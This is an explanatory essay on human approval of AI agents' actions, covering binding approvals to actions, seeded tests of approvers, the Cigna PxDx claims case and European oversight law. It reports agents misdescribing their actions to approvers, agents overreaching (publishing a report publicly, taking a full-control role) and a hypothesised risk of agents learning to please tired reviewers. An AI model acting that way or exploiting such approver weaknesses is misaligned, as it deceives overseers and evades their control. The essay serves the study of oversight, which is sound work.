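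The display was tested on simulated approvers, not people. In tests where the agent misdescribed its action, an approver that compared the display with the task let through 54% of the bad actions when the agent wrote the text and 3% when the gateway generated it. The generated display made no difference for a second approver, which accepted whatever the agent wrote, because the display still included the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. Removing the box reduced the share of bad actions this approver let through from 54% to 5%. If designers include the agent's reasons, people may rely on them even when they are labelled as untrusted.

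The researchers also used 15 language models as approvers. When the models saw only the agent's description, they refused 30% of the bad requests and none of the harmless ones. With the generated display, they refused 98% of the bad requests and 16% of the harmless ones. Most of the refusals of harmless requests happened because the test material contained dummy text, such as "report placeholder", in place of real content. Without those refusals, the 16% would have been about 2%.

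People would probably gain much less. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, adding the exact file and recipient to the prompt lowered unsafe approvals by only about 12 percentage points. That test was harder because it included cumulative violations, but the models also read every word of every request, which people don't.

Moving the approval to a phone had no measurable benefit over a trusted display on the agent's own computer. The researchers point out that their tests never tampered with that computer's screen, so they did not measure whether a phone helps when the screen is compromised. For ordinary work, a team could reasonably start by having the harness generate the display from the stored action, and reserve the separate device for large payments and other actions where a corrupted screen would be disastrous.

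### The cost of asking again

Hossain and colleagues recommend checking an action again if its details change after review. Taken literally, this means a new request for every typo corrected in an email, because comparing digests shows only that something changed, not how much. State versions have the same weakness. Terraform's version number rises with every new state snapshot, so adding a label to an unrelated server makes a waiting plan stale.

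The number of approval requests grows quickly with the wait between approval and action. Suppose relevant changes occur at an average rate of 0.5 an hour, each one cancels the approval, and the action runs an hour after it is approved. The chance that an approval survives the hour is exp(−0.5), or 61%, so one action takes about 1.6 approvals on average. If the wait is eight hours, it takes about 55, and the action may never run. Shortening the wait is therefore the least burdensome remedy, because it makes approvals safer and less frequent. The software should prepare everything it can in advance and ask only when it is ready to act.

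Code review shows what happens when a team doesn't do this. In *Why are my reviews being dismissed in my Pipeline*, a help page from the software company Gearset, Bazarova describes a team that approves several pull requests and merges the first. GitHub then dismisses the approvals of all the others, although their contents haven't changed. If the team has eight pull requests and reapproves all the remaining ones after each merge, it will give 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 36 approvals instead of eight. The 28 extra approvals are all for changes that somebody has already read, and reviewers will soon stop reading them.

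Some teams respond to an overly sensitive check by turning it off, which can leave them with no check at all. In the GitHub discussion *Can not merge pull requests after approval*, one user reported that turning off the dismissal of stale approvals let them merge their pull request, and called the behaviour a "weird bug" because nobody had added any commits.

Merge queues avoid some of this by automating the repeated work. GitHub's *Merge queue* explains that before GitHub had them, developers often had to update their branches and wait for new tests, then start again if a colleague merged first. Updating a branch can also change the diff and cancel its approval. The queue tests the combined code on a temporary branch without changing the developer's own branch.

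Another solution is to approve a range instead of an exact value. When someone buys groceries online, the shop doesn't know the final price until it has weighed the vegetables, perhaps at four in the morning. The European Banking Federation argued that asking the customer to approve again at that point would be inconvenient and add no security. The European Banking Authority answered that the customer approves a maximum. If the final amount is no higher, the approval remains valid. If it is higher, the bank has to ask again or decline the payment. An agent could likewise ask for approval of a purchase up to a maximum price, or a deletion of "up to 15 draft orders, all older than a year".

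European payment law also exempts some payments from a new approval, including payments to someone on the payer's list of trusted payees and later payments in a series with the same amount and payee. The payer still has to approve the list or the series at the start. Remote payments of up to €30 can be exempt too, but only while the total since the last full approval stays within €100 or there have been no more than five in a row. Without such a limit, many small unapproved changes can add up to one that the person would have refused.

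ASU has a comparable "allow similar" option. The amount can vary up to a cap and the wording up to a set length, but the recipient, account and file paths must stay the same. The permission covers one tool in one session and expires after a set time or number of uses. In one simulated test, the option reduced the share of unwanted actions from 20% to zero for an approver who read the requests but sometimes missed a detail. For an approver who allowed 30% of requests without reading them, it raised the share from 30% to 70%, because each careless approval also covered later actions. The simulated approvers follow invented rules, so the percentages are weak evidence about real people. But a broader approval needs a more careful reader, so it makes sense to offer it only at a quiet moment.

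A team can also narrow the state check by splitting its infrastructure into several Terraform records, so that a change to the website no longer cancels a plan for the database. But a smaller record leaves out more of the plan's dependencies. If invoicing has its own record, for example, the check is more likely to miss that team's use of `reports-2`. For a deletion, checking the dependency directly is better, for instance by checking at 11:00 whether any program has connected to the server since 10:00.

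When something has changed and a person has to decide again, the software should show what is different. At 11:00 the deployment program could make a new plan and compare it with the approved one. If the plans match and every change in them is easy to reverse, it could go ahead. Otherwise it should put the difference at the top of the new request, such as "Since you approved this at 10:00, the invoicing program has connected to `reports-2`." The engineer can read that in a few seconds, and it gives them a reason to change their answer, which a second copy of the original request would not.

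## Testing whether approvers catch bad actions

Binding ensures that the system runs what the approver allowed, even when they should have refused it. An organisation has to measure approvers' decisions to find out how often they allow bad actions. The approval rate is usually the figure it already has.

### What an approval rate can hide

As the earlier invented example showed, someone who approves 97% of requests may catch 15% of the bad ones or all of them.

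Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and suggests that many do so by reflex. Many probably do, but the 97% is poor evidence of it. If one prompt in 1,000 were bad, a perfect approver would approve 99.9%. Users refuse about 30 in 1,000, so at least 29 of those refusals would be of harmless actions. Presumably the user often just wanted the job done another way.

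Real approvers can also have the same approval rate but catch different shares of the bad actions. In Yan's experiment, the people who decided on every action approved 73% of them and stopped about 60% of the bad ones. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the people with the bare prompt also approved 73% of actions but stopped 45% of the bad ones.

### Running a seeded test

A seeded test uses harmless imitations of bad requests, so the tester knows the right answers in advance.

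The first step is to choose realistic bad requests, preferably from the organisation's own incidents. Anthropic describes some suitable examples from its own staff's sessions. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to use a role with full control of the account. Each bad request needs to be paired with a similar but harmless one, such as sending the same report to a second internal drive, because otherwise an approver could get a perfect score by refusing every upload.

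The next step is to insert the request harmlessly. Anthropic's researchers changed only the text that testers saw, which was fine in a test environment. In live work, that would show approvers one action and run another, which binding is meant to prevent. A complete dummy request with no connection to any tool is safer. The harness should intercept the answer before the agent sees it, then show the real request that was waiting. Any links in the dummy request should lead to matching evidence, or careful people will spot the fake from the mismatch instead of judging the action itself.

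Testing more often gives results sooner, but it also makes bad requests more common, which may make people look harder. If one real request in 1,000 is bad and someone answers 50 requests a day, adding tests at the same rate would give about one result a month. Adding one test per 100 requests would give a result every two days, but raise the share of bad requests from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

For every request, the harness should record the answer, the decision time and whether the approver opened the details. The detection rate is the share of seeded requests that approvers refuse, and the false refusal rate is the share of twins they refuse. A refused ordinary request may have been bad, so somebody has to check it before counting the refusal as a mistake. The tester should decide beforehand how to count an approver who asks a question instead of approving or refusing. If the action is irreversible,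 asking a question should probably count as a catch.

Approvers are debriefed right after they answer. They learn that the request was a test and which detail made it bad, and anyone who allowed it is asked whether they had noticed that detail. Those who overlooked it may need a better display, while those who saw it and thought it harmless need to know more about what the action does.

If the organisation then changes the prompt or trains its staff, it should test the staff again with new requests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, used a similar method to test Anthropic's automated reviewer. It gave Anthropic some successful attacks to learn from and withheld others. The improved reviewer caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic was given.

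### What airports learned from projected threats

Many airports test their baggage screeners during normal work by adding a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. A screener who spots the added image learns immediately that it was a test. Under EU rules, screeners who catch too few must retrain and pass an image test before they return to screening.

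These tests depend on realistic images. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied an airport where screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. They asked 51 screeners to judge 600 of the images. About a third (34%) had a visible flaw, such as an object that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

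If screeners had caught all of those unrealistic threats, they would have caught about 82% of the realistic ones, since (88 − 34) / 66 is 0.82. The flaws could therefore have inflated the score by at most about six percentage points. The greater worry is that screeners learn to look for signs of a fake instead of for weapons.

Fakes stood out much more in simple surroundings. Screeners judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the threat lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was in a bag. A fake command to wipe a server would also stand out in the middle of a session spent fixing spelling mistakes. A company could ask a few experienced approvers to rate how realistic its fake requests are before using them.

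Screeners also do better when threats are common. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, showed that trained staff miss rare targets too. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes how the screeners searched five sets of X-rays for guns, knives and bombs. Threats were common only in the fourth set. The screeners did better on that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, even though threats were rare again.

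Seeded tests can also show whether laboratory findings hold at work. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 studies on declining vigilance, only four of them in real workplaces. In one of the four, researchers mixed simulated data into live air traffic and found no decline among 16 radar operators. A study that small could easily miss a decline, but it is a reason not to assume that approvers lose vigilance as quickly as laboratory subjects do.

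### How testing changes the people tested

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeded cases make people better at finding the real ones. In their first experiment, students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the ordinary screens had a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra screens that all had a T, and pointed it out after each answer, the students found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens.

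In a later experiment, people looked for either a T or an O, and one of the two letters appeared on 80% of the extra screens. Detection of that letter on ordinary screens rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. Extra screens helped even without feedback, so people were probably responding to how often they saw each letter.

An approver who sees a fake deletion every week may therefore get better at catching deletions but hardly any better at catching data leaks. The effect would probably also be smaller in the workplace, because the extra screens in the first experiment raised the share of screens with a target from 10% to 25%, far more than one test per 100 requests would.

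Other attempts have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods researchers tried for reducing misses of rare targets. The only one that helped was showing bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also caused more false alarms. In Becker's experiments, false alarms stayed at around 2% or less. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases was no better than having two people screen each image.

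People also try harder when they know someone is watching. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which filming people improved their detection overall. A score from a testing programme that people know about will therefore tend to overstate how well they do without one. The score is misleading if a company tests for a month, reports it and stops, but not if the tests continue indefinitely, because the extra care is then part of how the approval step works. Each person's first test is the least affected, so those results are worth reporting separately.

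Keeping the tests secret would reduce the problem, but staff who find out may reasonably feel that their employer set a trap for them. They may also start to dismiss strange requests as tests instead of reporting them. It is fairer to tell staff that tests take place, what the company records and who sees the results, but not when the tests will come. Staff should report any suspicious request as if it were real. If it was a test, the debrief can end the alert within seconds. Testers should avoid lures such as a fake bonus or a colleague in distress, which mainly teach people to distrust their employer.

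### How many tests are enough

If an approver's true miss rate is *m*, the chance of passing *n* independent tests without a miss is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that a perfect score leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Tests without a miss | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

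If an approver catches every fake bad request in a set of *n* tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on their miss rate is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is more than about 20. Someone who catches 20 out of 20 may still miss one in seven real bad requests.

At 50 requests a day and one test per 100, it takes a single approver about six months to answer 60 tests. A team of ten gets there in 12 working days, but the pooled result is worth less than 60 independent tests, because some people are consistently better than others. If each person takes *k* tests and the correlation between one person's results is *ρ*, the tests are worth roughly

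*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

If ten approvers take six tests each, and results from the same approver have a correlation of 0.2, the 60 tests provide about as much information as 30 independent ones. A perfect score then rules out only miss rates above about 10%. The tests also need to vary, because catching 60 copies of the same fake deletion shows only that the team recognises that deletion.

Judging individual approvers on a few tests is especially unfair. An approver who catches 80% of bad requests has a 26% chance of missing at least two out of five test requests. One who catches only half of bad requests has a 19% chance of catching at least four. Five tests are enough to start a useful conversation with an approver, but far too few to rank or discipline anyone.

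Comparing two designs takes more tests than most teams would expect. If a new prompt raised the share of bad actions that approvers catch from 15% to 30%, a company would need about 120 tests of each version to have an 80% chance of showing the improvement.

### Comparing the agent experiments

The three main experiments on approving agents' actions produced very different detection rates.

| | Anthropic | Yan (every action approved by hand) | Hossain and colleagues |
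|---|---|---|---|
| Bad requests | One per session | 7 of 18 | 6 of 12 |
| Approvers | Professional testers | People outside the software industry | Volunteers from social media |
| Information shown | A permission prompt with a command | A plain description, with the data, recipient or amount | From a short description to the full history |
| Instructions | Do coding tasks; what was being measured stayed hidden | Supervise a new assistant, with no right or wrong answers | Review an agent's requests, after two practice rounds |
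| Detection rate | 13.6% | About 60% | 45% to 76% |
| False refusal rate | Not reported | About 6% | 8% to 14% |

Detection was far lower where bad requests were rare, as research on rare targets would predict. But expertise, information and instructions also differed, and any of them could account for much of the gap. Hossain and colleagues kept the share of bad requests at one half, and detection still rose by 31 percentage points as they improved the information. Yan's participants also had a higher detection rate than people with the bare prompt, even though a smaller share of the requests they saw were bad.

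The choice of bad actions also affects the results. Yan counted an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight as overreach, and 30 of the 34 people who decided on every action allowed it. Without that action, their detection rate would have been 68%. Many of them may have allowed the call because they thought it was a good idea, which is different from missing a dangerous command.

A rough calculation also suggests that rarity isn't the whole explanation. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Statisticians measure that ability, called sensitivity, as

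*z*(detection rate) − *z*(false refusal rate)

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. It comes to about 1.8 for Yan's approvers and 1.3 for people with the bare prompt. Suppose Anthropic's testers had one of these sensitivities and merely demanded more evidence before refusing. To catch only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, they must have refused very few harmless ones: about 0.2% at the higher sensitivity and 0.9% at the lower. If they refused 3%, as Claude Code's users do, they should have caught 47% or 27%.

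Anthropic could settle this part of the question by publishing how often the testers refused harmless prompts. If they refused around 3% of these, they were also worse at recognising danger, or weren't reading the prompts.

There are other reasons to doubt that approvers miss more bad actions when those actions are rare. Caruso and colleagues found signs that small studies exaggerate the effect of rarity. They also found a larger effect when people learned after every answer whether they were right, which approvers at work seldom do. In some experiments where people sorted things into categories without feedback, they counted more things as targets when targets became rare. Deciding whether a command is dangerous may be more like that sorting than like finding a T among Ls. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses when targets were rare, even among novices,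 possibly because its task was fairly easy.

The drop from 17% to 5% during Anthropic's sessions isn't clear evidence of fatigue either, because someone who has answered 50 harmless prompts may be tired but has also learned that bad prompts are rare. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* discusses the same ambiguity in radiologists' test sessions.

To separate the two, researchers could assign 480 developers at random to four groups of 120, with the same tasks, instructions and type of prompt:

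| | Final test after 20 requests | Final test after 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of requests are bad | 1 bad request beforehand | 5 bad requests beforehand |
| 50% of requests are bad | 10 bad requests beforehand | 50 bad requests beforehand |

Everyone then gets the same new bad request. If prevalence matters, the 50% groups will catch it more often than the 5% groups at the same point in the session. If fatigue matters, people will catch it less often after 100 requests than after 20, even where half the requests are bad. Giving everyone the same set of harmless requests would show whether the 5% groups had become less willing to refuse anything or worse at telling good requests from bad ones.

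Researchers shouldn't tell participants whether their answers were right, and should deduct pay both for approving bad requests and for refusing good ones. Even then, if 5% of the test requests are bad, that is probably much higher than the rate at work. At a rate of 0.1%, each participant would have to review about 1,000 requests to see even one bad request.

### Cheaper signals

Checking ordinary logs for careless approvers takes less effort than building a seeded test, but a fast approval is not always careless. An approval given half a second after a long, unfamiliar command appears is good evidence that the approver did not read it. A fast approval can also come from someone who has seen the same safe command a hundred times, or who read the command in the agent's output before the prompt appeared.

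Longer decision times are not good evidence that approvers catch bad actions. Yan's approvers took about eight seconds per action and stopped 60% of the overreach, while the people with the bare prompt took a median of 16 seconds and stopped 45% of the bad requests. Within Yan's experiment, people with standing rules spent about nine seconds on each prompt, slightly longer than those who approved everything by hand, but allowed far more of the overreach they saw. They may have taken longer partly because their prompts were harder, since the rules had removed several easy ones.

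Differences in care can also be too small to see in the timing. In the experiment with Ts and Os, the extra screens raised detection by nearly six percentage points overall, but people spent only about 5% longer on screens without a target. If a company announces that it flags fast approvals, people will simply wait a few seconds before clicking.

A record of no refusals is also weak evidence of how carefully someone checks requests. If one request in 1,000 is bad, a run of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no bad requests, so a perfect approver would usually allow all 200. Someone who refuses 3% at random will look more careful than the perfect approver.

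These signals can still help decide where to test first. A team that approves long database commands in under a second should get seeded tests before a team that opens the details each time. A survey would help less, because Yan's participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs. Their ratings did not differ reliably, even though the people with standing rules let through many more of the actions the assistant should not have attempted.

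## What an approver can be held responsible for

A test can show that approvers miss most bad requests without showing whose fault that is. After an accident, the log usually holds a name, a time and the word "approved", but that isn't enough to establish fault. 910 of Anthropic's 1,053 testers approved the dangerous command. If one of those approvals had wiped a real server, the approver would have made the same choice as about six in seven people in the same position.

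Even if a mistake is common, the approver isn't fully excused, because common mistakes such as speeding can still be careless. The approver deserves at least part of the blame if a competent person who was trying to do the job properly would have refused, given what was on the screen and the time available. Otherwise, the blame belongs to whoever designed the step, set the pace or gave the agent its access.

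### When an approval is a real decision

An approver makes a real decision only under these conditions:

1. Information: they can see, or easily find, the facts that make the action right or wrong.
2. Time: they can read those facts before they have to answer.
3. Competence: they can work out what the facts mean.
4. Authority: if they refuse, the action doesn't happen.
5. No penalty: refusing doesn't cost them pay, standing or a target they have to meet.

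The approver controls almost none of these. Mitchell and colleagues complain that companies tell users to "audit" and "double-check" an agent's work but give them hardly any way to do it. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also had to make choices with limited information about their agents. Some worked in a sandbox because they could never be certain what an agent would do. Those developers acted responsibly before any prompt appeared. A user can also be at fault at that stage, for example by giving an agent the production password when it only needs to fix a spelling mistake.

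An approver who lacked something they needed to check an action, such as time or information, is excused only for the mistakes that resulted. An engineer who had no time to read a long plan is not to blame for overlooking a deletion on page nine, but is to blame if they saw the deletion and approved it anyway. Someone who had a minute to spare and could have opened the list of branches with one click can't use the hidden list as an excuse. Signing for work that one knows one hasn't checked is a separate fault, because the signer has told other people that somebody looked, even if they didn't cause the harm.

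### Insurance claims refused in batches

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They used a system called PxDx, which checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on Cigna's list of diagnoses covered for that test or treatment. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. One former Cigna doctor said of the refusals, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

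At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in the two months, about 40 hours' work at that pace. Five minutes on each would have taken roughly 10,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 30 doctors, so she could not have given each claim that much time however conscientious she was.

Cost explains why the doctors refused claims so quickly. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal, in which a nurse and a doctor looked at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many of the cheaper claims instead. When it considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Ordinary review would have cost more than that, so the refusals made financial sense only if the doctor's part cost very little.

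Cigna disputes much of this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides state their case, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before signing. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to determine whether some services are medically necessary. Alan Muney, the doctor whose team created the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx refusals. He also said the system merely identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse.

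| Condition | Evidence that it was missing | Cigna's reply, or what remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Former staff say the doctors saw no patient records | Cigna says they saw the codes, the policy and other basic information |
| Time | Internal documents show an average of 1.2 seconds | Cigna calls the figure inaccurate |
| Competence | None, since the reviewers were doctors | Whether they knew the relevant field of medicine |
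| Authority | A former doctor described the job as "click and submit" | Cigna says doctors approved a refusal if they agreed with it |
| No penalty | Monthly scorecards showed how many cases each doctor had cleared | Whether Cigna ever penalised a doctor for working slowly |

If the reporting is right, the doctors had neither the information nor the time to make much use of their medical training. They would still be answerable for signing letters that implied a medical judgement. The company that built the process would be mainly responsible for the wrong refusals.

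Patients sued Cigna, whose policies said that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used its automated system. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected this argument. The court held that even the reading most generous to Cigna did not let an algorithm decide just because a medical director "pushes the button". It added that doctors allegedly can't even oversee the algorithm when they spend 1.2 seconds on a request.

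At that stage the court had to treat the patients' allegations as true, so its ruling does not establish that Cigna did what they say. The court dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. For three of the six patients, Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had played no part in the refusal, and the patients offered none to the contrary. In August 2026 the two sides were still questioning witnesses. Their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposes a deadline of 29 October for the patients to ask to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and gives a trial date of 30 November 2027.

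### What European and British law requires

The EU's AI Act places its oversight duties on companies and public bodies, not on the individual approver. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

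The wording on automation bias requires very little, because people can know about a bias and still have it. In the coding experiment described earlier, participants had read that the automatic checks were limited and still missed most of the defects. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize governance frameworks in general for listing what overseers must do but seldom addressing whether anyone could do it at every decision.

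These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, Article 14 might not cover a system like PxDx. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment in health insurance but doesn't mention claims, and its preamble excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. Article 14 won't cover most approvals of a coding agent's commands.

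Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Under guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2018, a company can't avoid this rule by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, so a doctor who never opens the patient's file would probably not qualify.

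In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. On this view, the decision may happen before the person who signs it gets involved.

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules allow more of these decisions than the old ones did. Inside Privacy quotes the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, as saying the law has moved from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". An organisation that makes a solely automated decision must tell the people affected and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene.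 Stricter rules still protect health data, so a British insurer that refused claims automatically would probably need the patient's explicit consent or another specific legal ground.

The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, in March 2026. Chambers, a legal publisher, explains that an employer using automated recruitment tools needs active and genuine involvement by someone who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. A successful appeal months later therefore doesn't turn an automated refusal into a human decision.

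In practice, organisations often seem to fall short on human oversight. An ICO report on more than 30 employers found that they often relied solely on recruitment software without effective human oversight, according to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman. The regulator's draft impact assessment, ICO (2026), also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

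Of the five conditions, these laws are most specific about competence and authority. None of them sets a minimum time per decision or forbids a quota. An inspector can check a reviewer's competence from their qualifications and their authority from a job description, but would need the decision logs to find out that the reviewer had 1.2 seconds per decision.

### How oversight can protect the system instead of the public

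In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares people who supervise machines to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest person becomes a "moral crumple zone" by taking the blame for a machine they barely controlled, which protects the technology and its owner.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led the operators to believe it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. A presidential commission named the operators' actions as the main reason the incident became serious, but also criticised their training and the control room. Like the signers at Bybit, the operators had acted on a display that did not show the true state of the system.

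The person who approves an action doesn't always take the blame for it. ProPublica named several of the doctors who signed refusals, but the patients sued Cigna. Approvers in small firms, or users who click "yes" on their own computers, may have no large company to take the blame for them.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examines 41 such policies and argues that people can't do the checking the policies expect of them. As a result, he says, the policies give false reassurance and let agencies adopt flawed systems without having to defend them. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, similarly warns lawmakers not to confuse human presence with human judgement.

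If the reporting on Cigna's PxDx system is accurate, doctors signed 300,000 refusals without reviewing the claims. Cigna needed a doctor's signature to refuse a claim on medical grounds. Without the signatures, it would have had to pay the claims, review them properly, or openly defend a policy of refusing them by computer.

Green's argument is weaker if it means that people can never oversee such systems. The volunteers who saw the linked view in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues refused about three-quarters of the unsafe requests, though half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Green's proposed remedy doesn't assume that oversight is impossible. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public could examine both before the agency went ahead. This puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants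 to rely on approvers.

Mitchell and colleagues add that overseeing a machine can make people worse at it. They build on Bainbridge's observation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes away the routine work that keeps operators skilled, yet operators must still step in when something difficult happens. A developer who no longer writes database commands will eventually find it harder to spot a bad one. The researchers want software makers to treat the overseer's needs as being as important as the agent's abilities, and employers to protect the overseer's skill and attention.

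Much of their evidence comes from people who use AI for their own work, such as students who wrote essays with a chatbot while researchers recorded their brain activity, so it is fairly indirect evidence about approvers. Spatola's experiments are more relevant. He reports that people who received direct answers from a system came to rely on it more and later missed even obvious errors.

Some of the best evidence on skill comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. Experienced doctors working without the software found growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. This fall of about a fifth is worrying, although the clinics did not assign the software at random and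 other things may have changed in those months.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They also argue that better displays won't solve the problem, since no display can remove a quota or give an approver knowledge they don't have, which seems right.

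### What approval still achieves

The case for keeping approval is that it deters careless proposals, records consent, brings in knowledge that the system lacks, and sometimes stops harm.

Some evidence suggests that responsibility makes people more careful. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by the researchers who ran the simulated flying task, reports that participants who were told they would have to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation errors than others. But accountability can't help much where people, unlike those in the flying task, have nothing to check the machine against.

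The need for approval is less likely to deter a proposer that is an agent, because an agent has no reputation to lose, although an employee who submits the agent's work under their own name does. Mitchell and colleagues raise a further possible risk, which they have not observed, if developers use approvals to train agents. Tired people approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, so an agent might learn to produce those instead of better work.

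An approval is a record of consent only when the approver is the person whose interests are at stake. If a customer approves a purchase of up to €200, the record can settle a later dispute with the bank, but a medical director's signature doesn't show what the patient agreed to.

A reviewer with the right information can get a refusal reversed, as happened in one PxDx case. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor with bone pain, had a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency, even though the test was meant to establish whether he had one. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

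The review happened only because van Terheyden persisted, and it corrected a mistake but didn't prevent it. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. If people with wrongly refused claims appeal at the same rate, 95% of the wrong refusals would stand even if every appeal succeeded.

Reviewers have also stopped harm in time. White and Lee (2021), in the BBC's *The Lazarus heist*, describe how hackers broke into Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 and sent 35 genuine-looking requests to move $951 million out of its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Many requests named a bank branch on Jupiter Street in Manila, and the Federal Reserve's software raised an alert because "Jupiter" was also the name of a ship under sanctions. Staff then reviewed the payments and stopped most of them. Five payments worth $101 million went through, including $20 million to a Sri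 Lankan charity. A bank employee noticed that the charity's name was misspelled, and the bank reversed that payment, but the hackers got the other $81 million.

Both the ship and the spelling mistake were luck, so we can't learn much from the case about how often reviewers succeed. But it shows a sensible division of work. The software selected a few payments out of thousands, and people with the authority to hold them examined them properly.

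### Which proposed duties have been tested

Employers could limit how many decisions each person makes, as American laboratories already must. Federal rules allow one person to examine at most 100 slides of cells for signs of cancer in 24 hours, and examining that many must take at least eight hours, or nearly five minutes per slide. The rules also forbid laboratories from using the maximum as a performance target. At 100 claims a day, the Cigna doctor would have needed 1,210 working days to get through 121,000 claims.

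Nobody has tested a limit of this kind on people who approve agents' actions. Going by the clinic records described earlier, a limit would probably help most if it led the employer to remove pointless requests. Requests over the limit must also wait, because if they went through automatically, an agent or an attacker could avoid review by sending enough requests to exceed the limit.

A second proposal is that approvers record their own view before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think?*, tested a version of this with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI. Some had to decide first and could then change their answer. Others had to wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. People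 gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chooses designs by customer satisfaction would tend to remove them.

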